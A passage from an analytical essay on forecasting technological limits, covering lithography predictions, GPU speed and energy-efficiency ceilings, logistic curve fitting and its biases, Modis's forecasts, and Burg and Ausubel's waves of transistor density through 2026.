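They do accept cost floors in a few cases. Experience can make a coal power plant cheaper to build, but coal itself costs about what it did 140 years ago, after inflation, because better mining methods have only made up for the loss of the easiest deposits. Biomass has a floor because landowners will grow food instead if energy crops pay too little. In both cases the floor comes from a specific input whose price can be checked. Some modelers tried the same argument for solar power, treating the equipment that conditions the electricity as a fixed cost, but similar equipment has also become cheaper with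 experience.

### The predicted limits of optical lithography

Engineers made a similar mistake about a performance limit, although they derived theirs from physics. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the silicon, a process called optical lithography. Finer lines allow smaller transistors. From 1977 on, experts kept predicting that X-rays or electron beams, with their much shorter wavelengths, would soon replace light. IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) investigated why the predictions kept failing.

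The experts used two standard formulas from optics:

smallest line = k1·wavelength/NA

depth of focus = k2·wavelength/NA²

The width of the narrowest line a lens can print is k1 × wavelength / NA, where NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of the size of the lens. The depth of focus, the distance over which the image stays sharp, is k2 × wavelength / NA², and it sets the margin for error in positioning the silicon. A larger lens therefore prints finer lines but reduces the depth of focus even faster. In the late 1970s k1 was about 1 and k2 was 0.5, and manufacturers wanted a depth of focus three times the width of the smallest line. This limited the numerical aperture to 0.5/3, or 0.167. The shortest usable wavelength seemed to be about 0.24 microns (240 nanometers), so the smallest possible line was 0.24/0.167, or 1.44 microns wide.

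During the 1980s all of these numbers except the wavelength changed. Lens makers raised the numerical aperture to 0.43, and manufacturers learned to work with a shallower depth of focus. Better coatings and more skillful users brought k1 down to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in research. With a k1 of 0.5 and the new lenses, light of the same wavelength prints a line 0.28 microns wide, a fifth of the supposed minimum. By the time Henderson was writing, experts had lowered their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected another technology to replace light within three or four years. In the 2000s chipmakers were still using ultraviolet light, and were printing lines narrower than 0.1 microns with it.

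The formulas were right, but the experts had put in numbers that described the lenses, coatings and factories of their own time. Henderson argues that after years of refining one design, people in the industry took those numbers for granted and mistook current performance for an absolute limit. Such a prediction can also fulfill itself if it persuades companies to move their research money elsewhere. If X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, historians could have concluded that optical lithography had reached a physical limit.

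Progress past the predicted limits was expensive. A lithography machine cost a few thousand dollars in the late 1960s and two to three million in 1994.

### A forecast of peak GPU speed

Epoch AI's 2022 forecast starts from data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The number of cores (units that calculate in parallel) and the size of the transistors together accounted for 95 percent of the variation in speed on a logarithmic scale. The number of cores had been doubling every 2.7 years, while the nominal transistor size, taken from the name of the manufacturing process, had been halving every 4.8 years. Epoch AI extended both trends until they reached a limit.

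The researchers were unsure where transistors would stop shrinking, so they drew the limit at random from a distribution that starts near 0.7 nanometers and lies mostly below 3. Once transistors stop shrinking, a chip of the same size can have more cores only if each core uses fewer transistors. The researchers therefore set a second limit, the minimum number of transistors per core. The lowest count in the data was 600,000, and the lowest among GPUs used for AI was about 2.4 million, so they drew this limit mostly from between those values.

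The forecast, based on 1,000 runs of the calculation, is that GPUs will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic. In each run, speed grows exponentially until transistors stop shrinking, grows more slowly until cores can't get any simpler, and then stops growing, which gives a line with two kinks rather than a sigmoid. The median dates for the kinks are 2030 and 2033.

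The true uncertainty is larger than those ranges. The model leaves out stacked chips, has no separate limit for heat, and assumes that designers won't simplify cores much further. When the researchers fitted the model to typical GPUs instead of the best ones, they got a higher ceiling, 3 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15, which makes no sense because the same physical limits apply to both. They put more trust in the lower figure. The discrepancy shows that the estimated ceiling depends partly on the slope of the past trend, not only on physics. *Predicting GPU performance* reports that the researchers had also wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found prices too hard to predict.

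The Rubin GPU, which NVIDIA is now shipping, performs 1.3 × 10^14 operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic. That is already within the range forecast for the final plateau, a year before the earliest date forecast for it. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the GPU's manufacturing process as 3-nanometer, so in the model's terms transistors still have room to shrink. A ceiling at the bottom of the range is therefore too low, unless Rubin's two pieces of silicon count as separate chips, each performing fewer than 10^14 operations a second. The top of the range is about eight times Rubin's speed. The best GPUs would reach it around 2034 if their speed keeps doubling every 2.7 years, the rate Epoch AI found, so the forecast could still be right.

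Epoch AI's forecast has become less relevant to AI, however, because it counts only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and excludes the specialized units that multiply matrices. Rubin performs 4 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.5 × 10^16 in 4-bit arithmetic, about 31 and 270 times its 32-bit speed. A plateau in 32-bit speed would be a poor guide to how fast such a chip can run an AI model.

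### A forecast of the energy limit

Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum number of operations per joule that a chip could ever perform using CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all digital chips. They added their estimates of the minimum energy needed to switch the transistors and to charge the wires between them.

A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. About a tenth of them switch in a typical operation, so a multiplication takes at least 30 switches. Control circuits and other overhead could raise that to 3,000. Each switch takes between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, and the lower figure is about ten times Landauer's minimum. The energy used by the wires depends on their length, their capacitance and the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues assumed that the voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.1. Capacitance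 per centimeter had hardly changed since 2007, and they allowed for at most a tenfold improvement.

"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" estimates the ceiling by drawing values at random from a range for each uncertain input. Its central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. The standard deviation is about a factor of five, so a limit at 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency would not be surprising. GPU efficiency had been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would reach the central estimate in the early 2040s. A limit five times lower or higher would move that date about six years earlier or later.

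According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data center can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, together performing 1.4 × 10^21 four-bit operations a second. That is 1.4 × 10^13 operations per joule, so efficiency could still improve about 340-fold before reaching the central estimate. For 16-bit arithmetic, the remaining factor is about 180. The factors differ because Ho and colleagues assumed that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, while Rubin performs only about 9 times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones. Both factors are somewhat too high for the chips alone, since the 100 megawatts also power the rest of the data center.

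This estimate has some of the same weaknesses as the lithography forecasts. The minimum energy per switch follows from thermal noise, which will not change, but the number of transistors per operation and the capacitance of the wires are extrapolated from present designs. Ho and colleagues also exclude reversible computing, optical connections and chips that calculate inside their memory, any of which could exceed their limit. But they give a range for every input, so later researchers can find out which ones were wrong. They contrast their approach with a 2005 estimate that the technology of the time could reach about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. The Rubin data center performs about 13 billion, but nobody can say whether the 2005 estimate failed, because it had no stated uncertainty and no definition of which later chips count as 2005 technology.

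Useful work per joule can keep rising even after operations per joule reach a limit. In *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, Hsiao (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that Rubin systems produce about ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) per megawatt as the previous generation. According to Tom's Hardware, Rubin is only 3.5 to 5 times as fast as its predecessor at 4-bit arithmetic, so much of the gain must have come from other improvements, such as faster memory and better use of the chips.

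The energy limit also implies a cost floor, because computing would still require electricity even if the hardware were free, just as a coal plant would still require coal. An H100 cost about 30,000 dollars in 2023, and running it for five years uses about 3,000 dollars of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the central estimate of the limit, the electricity for the same work would cost about 15 dollars, which is about 2,300 times less than the original total of 33,000 dollars. If price-performance kept improving by 49 percent a year, its recent rate for AI chips, the cost would reach this floor in about 19 years. Cheaper electricity would lower the floor, and so would a technology that Ho and colleagues left out.

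## Estimating a ceiling from an unfinished curve

A forecaster with no independent estimate of a limit can try to estimate one by fitting a logistic curve to the data and seeing where it levels off. This works well when the curve is nearly finished. Earlier on, very different ceilings fit the data about equally well, and the one that fits best is often too low.

### Fitting a logistic curve

A logistic curve has three unknowns: the ceiling M, the growth rate a and the inflection point t0. The data are dates and values, such as the highest transistor count among each year's new processors. Forecasters often use only each year's record so that cheap or outdated designs don't pull the curve down.

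The method of least squares finds the values of the three unknowns that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the observations and the curve at each date. Squaring keeps positive differences from canceling negative ones. No formula gives the answer directly for a logistic curve, so a program starts from a guess and adjusts it until the sum stops falling.

The starting guess matters because the program can get stuck at values that fit better than any close to them but are not the best overall. The slope of the early points on a logarithmic chart gives a starting growth rate. If the latest points have flattened out, their level gives a starting ceiling, and the date when the data passed half that level gives a starting inflection point. An unfinished curve has not flattened out, so the forecaster has to guess the starting ceiling and should try several values.

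Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, applied these steps to the number of transistors per square millimeter on leading chips from 1959 to 2013. They took starting ceilings from the ends of periods of growth, and starting growth rates from the slopes before growth slowed. Their program generated many random sets of values, kept the best-fitting ones and searched again among those. They estimated margins of error with the bootstrap, which refits the curve to many random resamplings of the data and records how much the answers vary. On an unfinished curve, these margins can be too narrow because every resampling lacks the same future data.

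### Linear and logarithmic errors

The forecaster also has to decide whether to measure misses in units or in percentages. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every two years for 20 years, reaching 1,024. A 10 percent miss is 0.1 units at the start and about 102 units at the end. A fit with linear errors squares the misses in units, so the last miss counts about a million times as much as the first. With one observation a year, the latest point has half the total weight and the latest three have seven-eighths.

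A fit with logarithmic errors compares the logarithms of the observed and predicted values, so a 10 percent miss counts the same at any date. Each of the 21 points has about 5 percent of the weight, and the latest three together have 14 percent.

The choice between logarithmic and linear errors should depend on the errors in the data. Logarithmic errors suit transistor counts, which scatter around their trend by a percentage of their value, while linear errors suit a survey of internet use, which may be off by two or three percentage points at almost any level. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, recommends a more general method: dividing each data point's distance from the curve by that point's uncertainty, then squaring the result. This requires knowing the uncertainties, and he concedes that forecasters can usually estimate them only roughly for things like product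 sales.

The latest points are the most informative for estimating a ceiling, because a slowdown appears there first. Linear errors give those points more weight, but then a single unusual chip can change the estimated ceiling a lot. Fitting with logarithmic errors gives a steadier growth rate but makes a slowdown easy to miss, because a slightly lower growth rate can account for most of a slight bend.

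### The corrected Akaike criterion

A logistic curve can always fit at least about as well as an exponential, because with a high enough ceiling the two are practically the same curve. To judge whether a better fit justifies the extra unknown, forecasters often use the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score for which lower is better:

AICc = n·ln(S/n) + 2k + 2k(k+1)/(n - k - 1)

Here n is the number of data points, S is the sum of the squared misses, and k is the number of quantities estimated from the data, including the size of the scatter. The first term measures how badly the curve fits. The other terms penalize complexity, and the last of them, the correction, is large when there are few data points.

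The value of k is 3 for an exponential and 4 for a logistic curve. With 20 data points the penalties are 7.5 and 10.7, so the logistic curve gets the better score only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by at least 15 percent. With 10 data points the reduction has to be at least 45 percent.

Only differences between scores matter, and only when the curves are fitted to the same data with the same kind of errors. Burg and Ausubel found a score of -26 for an exponential whose growth rate changes once and -40 for a chain of two logistic curves. The exponential's score is 14 points higher, and by the usual rule of thumb, a difference of more than 10 leaves the higher-scoring curve with almost no support.

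The criterion compares how well curves fit the existing data, which may be a poor guide to the future. Early in logistic growth, the exponential will often score better because the ceiling has had no visible effect yet, so a better score is not evidence that there is no ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 1998 warning from Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who had simulated data from known curves and found that measures of fit alone were an inadequate guide to which curve the data came from.

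### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

The relative gap between a logistic curve and the exponential it follows at the start depends only on the penetration, p. If u = a(t - t0), the logistic curve is M/(1 + e^(-u)) and the exponential is M·e^u. Dividing the exponential by the logistic gives 1 + e^u, so the exponential is higher by a fraction e^u, which equals p/(1 - p).

The exponential is therefore 11 percent above the logistic at 10 percent penetration, 15 percent above at 13 percent, 33 percent above at 25 percent, and 100 percent above at the inflection point. Modis suggests that most people would consider a 15 percent gap significant because it is large enough to tell the two processes apart. That may be true of two curves on a chart, but a forecaster has only scattered points. If transistor counts double every two years, a chip that ships five months late is enough to produce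 a 15 percent gap.

The next table compares two logistic curves that start at 1 and initially double every two years. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 10,000.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Higher curve divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 60 | 64 | 1.06 |
| 16 | 204 | 250 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 506 | 929 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 804 | 2,906 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 970 | 7,662 | 7.9 |

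After 12 years and almost six doublings, a tenfold difference in the ceiling has changed the level by only 6 percent. Even that overstates how well the data can distinguish the two ceilings, because the forecaster doesn't know the growth rate exactly. If the curve with the higher ceiling had an initial doubling time ten days longer, both curves would reach 60 in year 12 and differ by at most 2.5 percent before then. By year 20, the curve with the lower ceiling would be at 506 and the other at about 850.

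Sandberg and colleagues explain that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about what will slow it. After the inflection point, the data determine the ceiling well but the initial growth rate poorly. When they plotted the misfit for different combinations of ceiling and inflection point, they found a long band of combinations that fitted about equally well. A forecaster can check for this by setting the ceiling to a series of values and refitting the growth rate and inflection point each time. If the misfit hardly changes between a ceiling of 1,000 and one of 10,000, the forecast should give the whole range.

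In principle, three exact measurements determine a logistic curve, because its growth rate falls linearly as its level rises, from the very start. Real growth may slow in another way. Sandberg and colleagues describe a sigmoid that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. They give technology adoption as a possible example, because early adopters may behave differently from the majority. No amount of data from the first half of such a curve, however precise, would contain any information about the ceiling. Fitting a logistic curve to that data would still produce a definite ceiling, but it would come from the choice of curve.

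### How large the errors are

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the errors in fitted S-curves with a Monte Carlo study. They generated data from logistic curves, added random noise, and fitted about 35,000 curves to the results. They varied the amount of noise and how much of the curve the data covered, and published tables of the expected errors for other forecasters to use.

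Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence. The error grows quickly when the data cover less of the curve. Debecker and Modis (2020), in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, reproduce a chart from the original study of fits to the first 20 percent of a curve. Fits with a lower growth rate had a higher ceiling, and a growth rate just 10 percent lower could go with a ceiling twice as high.

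For a curve that is 23 percent complete, Modis quotes an error in the estimated ceiling of up to 75 percent in either direction, at 90 percent confidence. If the estimated ceiling is 100, the current level is 23 and the true ceiling could be anywhere from 25 to 175. So growth could be almost over, or the quantity could still increase more than sevenfold.

He applies that margin to a logistic curve fitted to world population since the time of Christ, which gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people. But the 6 billion people alive in 2000 were about 0.3 percent of that ceiling, not the 23 percent he gives. One of his numbers must be wrong, and if it is the 23 percent, the uncertainty is much larger than he says.

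The study's margins are also minimums, because the simulated data came from logistic curves with fixed ceilings. Actual growth may follow some other curve, or the ceiling may rise during the forecast period, as it did for Modis's internet forecast.

Debecker and Modis point out that a forecast becomes less interesting as it becomes more accurate, because more of the growth has already happened. In the table of two ceilings, the lower curve reaches half its ceiling around year 20 and 80 percent of it by year 24. A forecaster who waited until the halfway point would have only a few years to give a useful warning.

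### The bias toward a low ceiling

Modis says that all fitting programs are biased toward a low ceiling and that noisy data make the bias worse. He compensates by making several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, which usually weights recent points heavily. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error at 95 percent confidence. His method moves the estimate in the right direction but doesn't determine how large the correction should be.

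Sandberg and colleagues found that fitted ceilings tend toward twice the current level, which puts the inflection point of a logistic curve at the present. In their simulation of an epidemic, the estimated inflection point moved later with each later forecast until the real one arrived. They found the same pattern in published forecasts. A July 2020 forecast put the eventual number of COVID-19 infections worldwide at 14.12 million, but by 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. Forecasters have also repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production while production kept rising.

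Part of the reason may be that forecasters treat high and low random errors differently. If the last few points happen to be low, the program fits them as the start of a slowdown and returns a ceiling not far above them. If they happen to be high, it returns an enormous ceiling or none at all, and the forecaster is likely to reject that result or impose a limit.

Knowing one of the curve's other parameters in advance can help in estimating the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues tested this on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. They estimated the ceiling from five noisy points before the inflection point and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate also had to be estimated, and 1.04 when it was known. But they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Someone who ignored the data and picked the middle of that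 range, 1, would have been exactly right, so the averages make the method look better than it is. Sandberg and colleagues also warn that a single fit is far less certain than an average of 500.

Another rule of thumb, from a 2020 paper on COVID-19, is that predictions become reliable once growth has passed a third of the ceiling. This rule is circular unless the ceiling is known from another source. Without such a source, Sandberg and colleagues advise treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound.

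### Modis's forecast of AIDS deaths

In the late 1980s, when some people feared that AIDS threatened humanity's survival, Modis fitted a logistic curve to the share of US deaths caused by AIDS, using data through 1988. The curve leveled off at 2.3 percent, with growth almost complete by 1994. Later data matched the curve, and the share stopped rising around 1995.

Afterward it fell, which a rising logistic curve cannot predict. Modis attributes the fall to better medication, and the earlier leveling off to society's "subconscious collective concern". The fit is no evidence for that explanation of the leveling off, since a limited number of people at high risk, or deliberate changes in behavior, could produce the same curve.

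Doctors in the United States first reported AIDS in 1981. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so one that starts around then and is nearly complete in 1994 has its midpoint around 1988. Modis's data therefore covered roughly half the curve, as Debecker and Modis's rule of thumb requires. The rule also requires data accurate to within 10 percent, and Modis's may not have been. When he updated the curve ten years later, he found that the old figures had been revised by as much as 80 percent.

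### Modis's forecast of transistor counts

Modis's 2012 chapter includes a logistic curve for the number of transistors on a microprocessor. Gordon Moore had said he expected about three more generations of chips. Three doublings would multiply the count by eight, but Modis reasoned that a gradual slowdown would make the increase smaller. He therefore constrained the curve to level off by the late 2020s instead of letting the data determine its ceiling, and he called this constraint conservative.

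The axis on the linear version of his chart ends at 10 billion transistors, which suggests a fitted ceiling of about that height. His factor of eight allows a higher ceiling of about 25 billion, since Intel's Poulson, the newest processor on the chart, has 3.1 billion transistors.

The table compares manufacturers' counts for more recent chips with both figures. Modis's forecast was about processors, so GPUs and packages with several pieces of silicon appear only for contrast.

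| Chip | Type | Transistors | Multiple of 10 billion | Multiple of 25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Telum II, in mainframes since 2025 | Processor, one piece of silicon | 43 billion | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Apple M3 Max, 2023 | Processor with a built-in GPU, one piece | 92 billion | 9 | 4 |
| Half of NVIDIA's Rubin, 2026 | GPU, one piece | 168 billion | 17 | 7 |
| NVIDIA's Rubin, 2026 | GPU, two pieces | 336 billion | 34 | 13 |

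Telum II is the fairest comparison, and it exceeds even the higher ceiling. The record transistor count for a processor cannot fall, so the ceiling was too low for 2026 as well. APNIC's *Chipping away at Moore's Law* (2023) gives about 100 billion transistors for individual chips in the mid-2020s, but doesn't separate processors from GPUs. Our World in Data's 58.2 billion for 2021 is a poor comparison because it matches AMD's count for the MI250X, a GPU made of two pieces of silicon.

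The exponential forecast also did badly. If the count had doubled every two years after Poulson, a processor would have had about 280 billion transistors in 2025, more than six times as many as Telum II. The count actually doubled about every 3.4 years between Poulson and Telum II, both large server processors on one piece of silicon. Growth slowed, as Modis expected, but continued past the point where he thought it would stop.

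### Why one forecast succeeded and the other failed

The AIDS data covered enough of the curve to show growth slowing, so the fit could estimate a ceiling. Modis estimated that transistor counts in 2012 were at about 12.5 percent of their ceiling. At that point the exponential is only 14 percent above the logistic, and the data would have fitted a much higher ceiling about as well. He cited Poulson's count as evidence for the S-curve, but a single chip's count can differ from the trend by that much because of the chip's size or launch date.

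The transistor ceiling therefore came from the constraint, and could be no more reliable than Moore's expectation of three more generations. Moore had already changed his estimate of when the end would come, from around 2005 (based on his 1995 expectation of five more generations, at two years each) to about 2015 by the time of Modis's chapter.

The constraint also turned a limit on the size of transistors into a limit on their number, but a larger chip can hold more transistors of the same size. Burg and Ausubel found that the area of leading processors had doubled about every 8.3 years. According to Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*, the pace of miniaturization has now markedly leveled off. A forecast of transistor size might therefore have done better than Modis's forecast of transistors per processor.

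Two forecasts are too few to show how often the method works, especially when the forecaster chose to publish one of them as a success. By 2007 Modis had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves, and some of them would have matched later data by luck. Measuring the method's reliability would require scoring every forecast in a set chosen before anyone knew the results.

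## Chains of S-curves and the density of transistors

A forecast ceiling can turn out too low, as Modis's did for transistor counts, because a new technology starts to grow as the old one levels off. Forecasters describe this succession with a multi-logistic curve, a chain of logistic curves that may have no overall ceiling even though each curve in it does.

### Adding one wave to another

The formula is a sum of logistic curves:

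x(t) = M1/(1 + e^(-a1(t-t1))) + M2/(1 + e^(-a2(t-t2))) + ...

M1 is the amount the first wave adds, a1 is its initial growth rate, and t1 is its midpoint. The other waves have their own values of M, a and t. A wave's characteristic time, the time it takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, is 4.39/a years.

Suppose the first wave levels off at 10 and the second adds 90. When the second wave is 1 percent complete, it has added 0.9, so the total is only 9 percent above the old plateau. When it is 10 percent complete, the total has nearly doubled. So a forecaster looking at a plateau can't tell from the total whether another wave has already started to grow.

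A sum of S-curves makes literal sense for something like miles of railway, because the old lines are still there when new ones open. For transistor density, the sum is only a convenient way to draw a stepped curve, since a new chip doesn't contain the previous generation's transistors alongside its own.

### Bounded and unbounded chains

Suppose a new S-curve multiplies the level by ten every nine years. A factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, so the level doubles every 2.7 years on average, or about 33 months. The chain therefore follows an exponential trend indefinitely, although growth speeds up and slows down within each curve.

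If each step multiplies the level by only the square root of the previous factor (10, then 3.16, then 1.78), it is half as tall as the one before on a logarithmic scale. The whole chain is then only twice as tall as its first step, so the level never passes 100 times its starting value.

| Year | Every step is tenfold | Each factor is the square root of the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |
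| 18 | 100 | 32 |
| 27 | 1,000 | 56 |
| 36 | 10,000 | 75 |
| Ceiling | none | 100 |

A chain of S-curves has a ceiling only if its steps shrink fast enough. If, on a logarithmic scale, the second step is half as tall as the first, the third a third as tall, the fourth a quarter as tall, and so on, the chain has no ceiling, though it takes 99 years to reach 1,000 instead of the 27 it would take with equal steps.

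The chain's growth also depends on how long each step takes. If every step is tenfold but takes twice as long as the one before, the chain still has no ceiling, but it eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. If each step takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many steps fit into 18 years, and the chain becomes infinite at a definite date, like a hyperbola.

Every technology has a limit, but progress across successive technologies may not have one. Whether it does depends on the size and timing of steps that haven't happened yet. The two chains in the table are identical for the first nine years, so data from those years can't distinguish them.

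### Waves of transistor density from 1959 to 2013

Burg and Ausubel looked for such a chain in transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimeter. For each year they took the densest chip from Fairchild Semiconductor or Intel, because their chips form the longest public series and Gordon Moore held senior posts at both companies. The series ends in 2013 because Intel stopped publishing its products' transistor counts and chip areas in 2014.

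Transistor density measures miniaturization separately from growth in chip size. In this series, the number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later. Part of that growth came from larger chips, so density doubled more slowly.

The first fit was a stepwise exponential, a curve whose growth rate changes once. Density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that, which is tenfold every nine years. Every data point from 1999 on was well above this curve, a systematic error.

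Next they fitted a chain of two logistic waves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008 and a characteristic time of 9.5 years each. Finally they fitted six waves, which scored best on the corrected Akaike criterion, with -46 compared with -40 for the two waves and -26 for the stepwise exponential.

Burg and Ausubel give each wave's saturation level as a base-10 logarithm, so an increase of 1 means a tenfold increase in density. The table converts their six levels into ordinary numbers.

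| Midpoint | Characteristic time (years) | Level, as a logarithm | Transistors per square millimeter | Multiple of the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.1 | 1.26 | 18 | |
| 1972 | 5.5 | 2.54 | 350 | 19 |
| 1980 | 7.5 | 3.45 | 2,800 | 8 |
| 1991 | 5.3 | 4.49 | 31,000 | 11 |
| 1999 | 4.9 | 5.83 | 680,000 | 22 |
| 2008 | 9.5 | 6.95 (printed as 9.95) | 8.9 million | 13 |

The printed level for the last wave, 9.95, must be a misprint, probably for 6.95. A level of 9.95 would mean about 9 billion transistors per square millimeter, but the printed margin of error runs from 6.9 to 7.0, or 8 to 10 million. The two-wave fit also levels off at 7.0, and an 18-core Intel server processor from 2014 has 8.4 million transistors per square millimeter. The two-wave results contain a similar error, with the first level printed as 3.0 and its margin as 3.45 to 3.50. The correct level is probably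 within that margin, because Burg and Ausubel write that the first wave saturated at about half the height of the second on the logarithmic scale.

Burg and Ausubel summarize the pattern as at least a tenfold increase in density within about six years, followed by at least three years of almost no growth. By this account, transistors shrank rapidly for only two-thirds of their history. They suggest that growth pauses because manufacturers need time to sell products based on an established process before paying for the next one.

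### How strong the evidence for six waves is

Each wave has three parameters, so the six-wave curve has 18. The data contain one observation a year for at most 55 years, or about three observations per parameter. The Akaike criterion penalizes extra parameters, and the six-wave curve still scores 6 points better than the two-wave curve. This is a moderate advantage; a difference of 10 points would practically rule out the two-wave curve.

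The penalty doesn't account for the search for the waves. Before fitting the curves, Burg and Ausubel ran a program that looked for periods when density grew by more than about 35 percent a year and then stayed nearly level for at least four years. They used the results to choose the number of waves and the starting values for the fit. They argue that taking these values from the data reduces the risk of overfitting, which is when a curve follows random scatter instead of the underlying trend. But a program that looks for bursts of growth will also find some in random scatter. And since this one selected growth that was followed by level years, flat stretches after the waves are to be expected.

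One could test how serious this problem is by simulating densities that grow at a constant average rate, with random delays from year to year, and counting how many waves the same procedure finds. Burg and Ausubel don't report such a test. They don't compare their waves with an exponential whose rate changes twice either, though that might also remove the systematic error after 1999.

The published scores are also hard to reconcile with the published errors. The typical error falls from 0.071 for the stepwise exponential to 0.034 for the two-wave curve. Even with only 30 data points, that drop should improve the score by about 40 points, but the reported improvement is 14. Burg and Ausubel may have calculated the errors and the scores on different scales.

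They match the first wave to the planar transistor of 1959, for example, and the third to the silicon gate, which Intel used in its 1971 processors. Some of the matches are loose. They link the fifth wave to Intel's 80486 processor of 1989, but by their own figures the wave's rapid growth didn't start until about 1996. Chipmakers introduced so many inventions in these decades that a wave at almost any date would be close to one.

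Data from a single manufacturer can also make that company's delays look like a limit of the technology. eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?* raises this objection, noting that Intel's progress had stalled in recent years while TSMC and Samsung continued to advance.

### Transistor density in 2025 and 2026

When Burg and Ausubel wrote in 2021 that the next pulse of miniaturization was due, it had already happened at TSMC. The TSMC version of Apple's 2015 A9 phone chip had about 19 million transistors per square millimeter. Apple's 2018 A12 had 83 million, and its 2020 M1 laptop processor had 134 million, about 15 times the level of the last wave. Intel's 2023 Sapphire Rapids server processors had only about 30 million.

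Growth slowed after 2020. The A17 phone chip of 2023 had 183 million transistors per square millimeter, 36 percent more than the M1 of 2020. In the five years before the M1, density had increased sevenfold. This fits Burg and Ausubel's account, which predicts a slow period after a fast rise, but a few Apple chips are weaker evidence than a full yearly series.

The newest manufacturing processes are called 2-nanometer. TSMC's N2 is in high-volume production and Intel's 18A has entered manufacturing, according to TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison*. Tom's Hardware's *Apple A20 Pro powers iPhone Duo, 18 Pro* reports that Apple's first phone chip of this generation came out in September 2026. TechInsights estimates densities of 313 million transistors per square millimeter for TSMC, 238 million for Intel and 231 million for Samsung, as cited in All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer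 Process and the Performance Trap*.

Those figures are not comparable with the last wave's 8.9 million because they describe only the most tightly packed logic circuits. A whole chip also contains memory, analog circuits and connections to the outside, so its density depends on the mix. The figures are also partly estimated. According to Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, TechInsights measured TSMC's previous process by taking chips apart and then applied the company's announced improvement, and for Intel it estimated the transistor spacing.

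TSMC has announced that its new process improves density by a little more than 15 percent over its 3-nanometer process. If whole chips improve by the same amount, the A17's successors in the new process would have about 210 million transistors per square millimeter, roughly 24 times the level of the last wave.

Burg and Ausubel based their projection on what they call "a speculative leap". They reduced each of the six waves to its midpoint and fitted one large logistic curve, a "hyperlogistic", to the six points. The curve levels off after "one or possibly two more pulses". If each pulse raises density tenfold, the ceiling is about 90 million transistors per square millimeter after one pulse and 900 million after two.

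Density has passed the first of those ceilings. It could still be in the first pulse if that pulse is unusually large. A pulse as large as the 22-fold wave of the 1990s would end at about 200 million. The second ceiling is more than four times the present density of whole chips, so the projection could still be right.

A second pulse would be late, though. TSMC's chips passed half their 2023 density around 2018. Even the longest gap between midpoints in the original six waves, 11 years, would put the next midpoint in 2029. A tenfold pulse centered on that date, with a characteristic time of six years, would have about doubled density by now, far more than the 15 percent increase that TSMC announced.

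The size of atoms is unlikely to be limiting transistor density. At 313 million transistors per square millimeter, each has a patch of silicon about 57 nanometers across, including its share of the surrounding space, and at 900 million the patch would still be 33 nanometers across. Cost may be a bigger obstacle. Jones discusses reports that TSMC would charge 30,000 dollars for a wafer, the disk of silicon from which chips are cut, compared with less than 20,000 for its 3-nanometer process. Paying 1.5 times as much for 1.15 times the density would raise the cost of a transistor by about 30 percent, but Jones expects the actual price to be lower.

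Burg and Ausubel suggested that demand from AI could pay for the next pulse. They cited a chip that the startup Cerebras had already built for AI, which has 1.2 trillion transistors and takes up most of a wafer. As eeNews Europe points out, the increase is in the chip's size, not its density. AI's demand for computation may therefore lead to larger chips and more of them without producing another wave of miniaturization.

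### The dispute over the envelope

Kurzweil and Modis agree that individual technologies follow S-curves, but disagree about the overall curve that a chain of them forms. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) writes that innovation "turns the S curve of any specific paradigm into a continuing exponential". He counts five paradigms, or methods of building computers, since the 1890s: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the fifth to reach its limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

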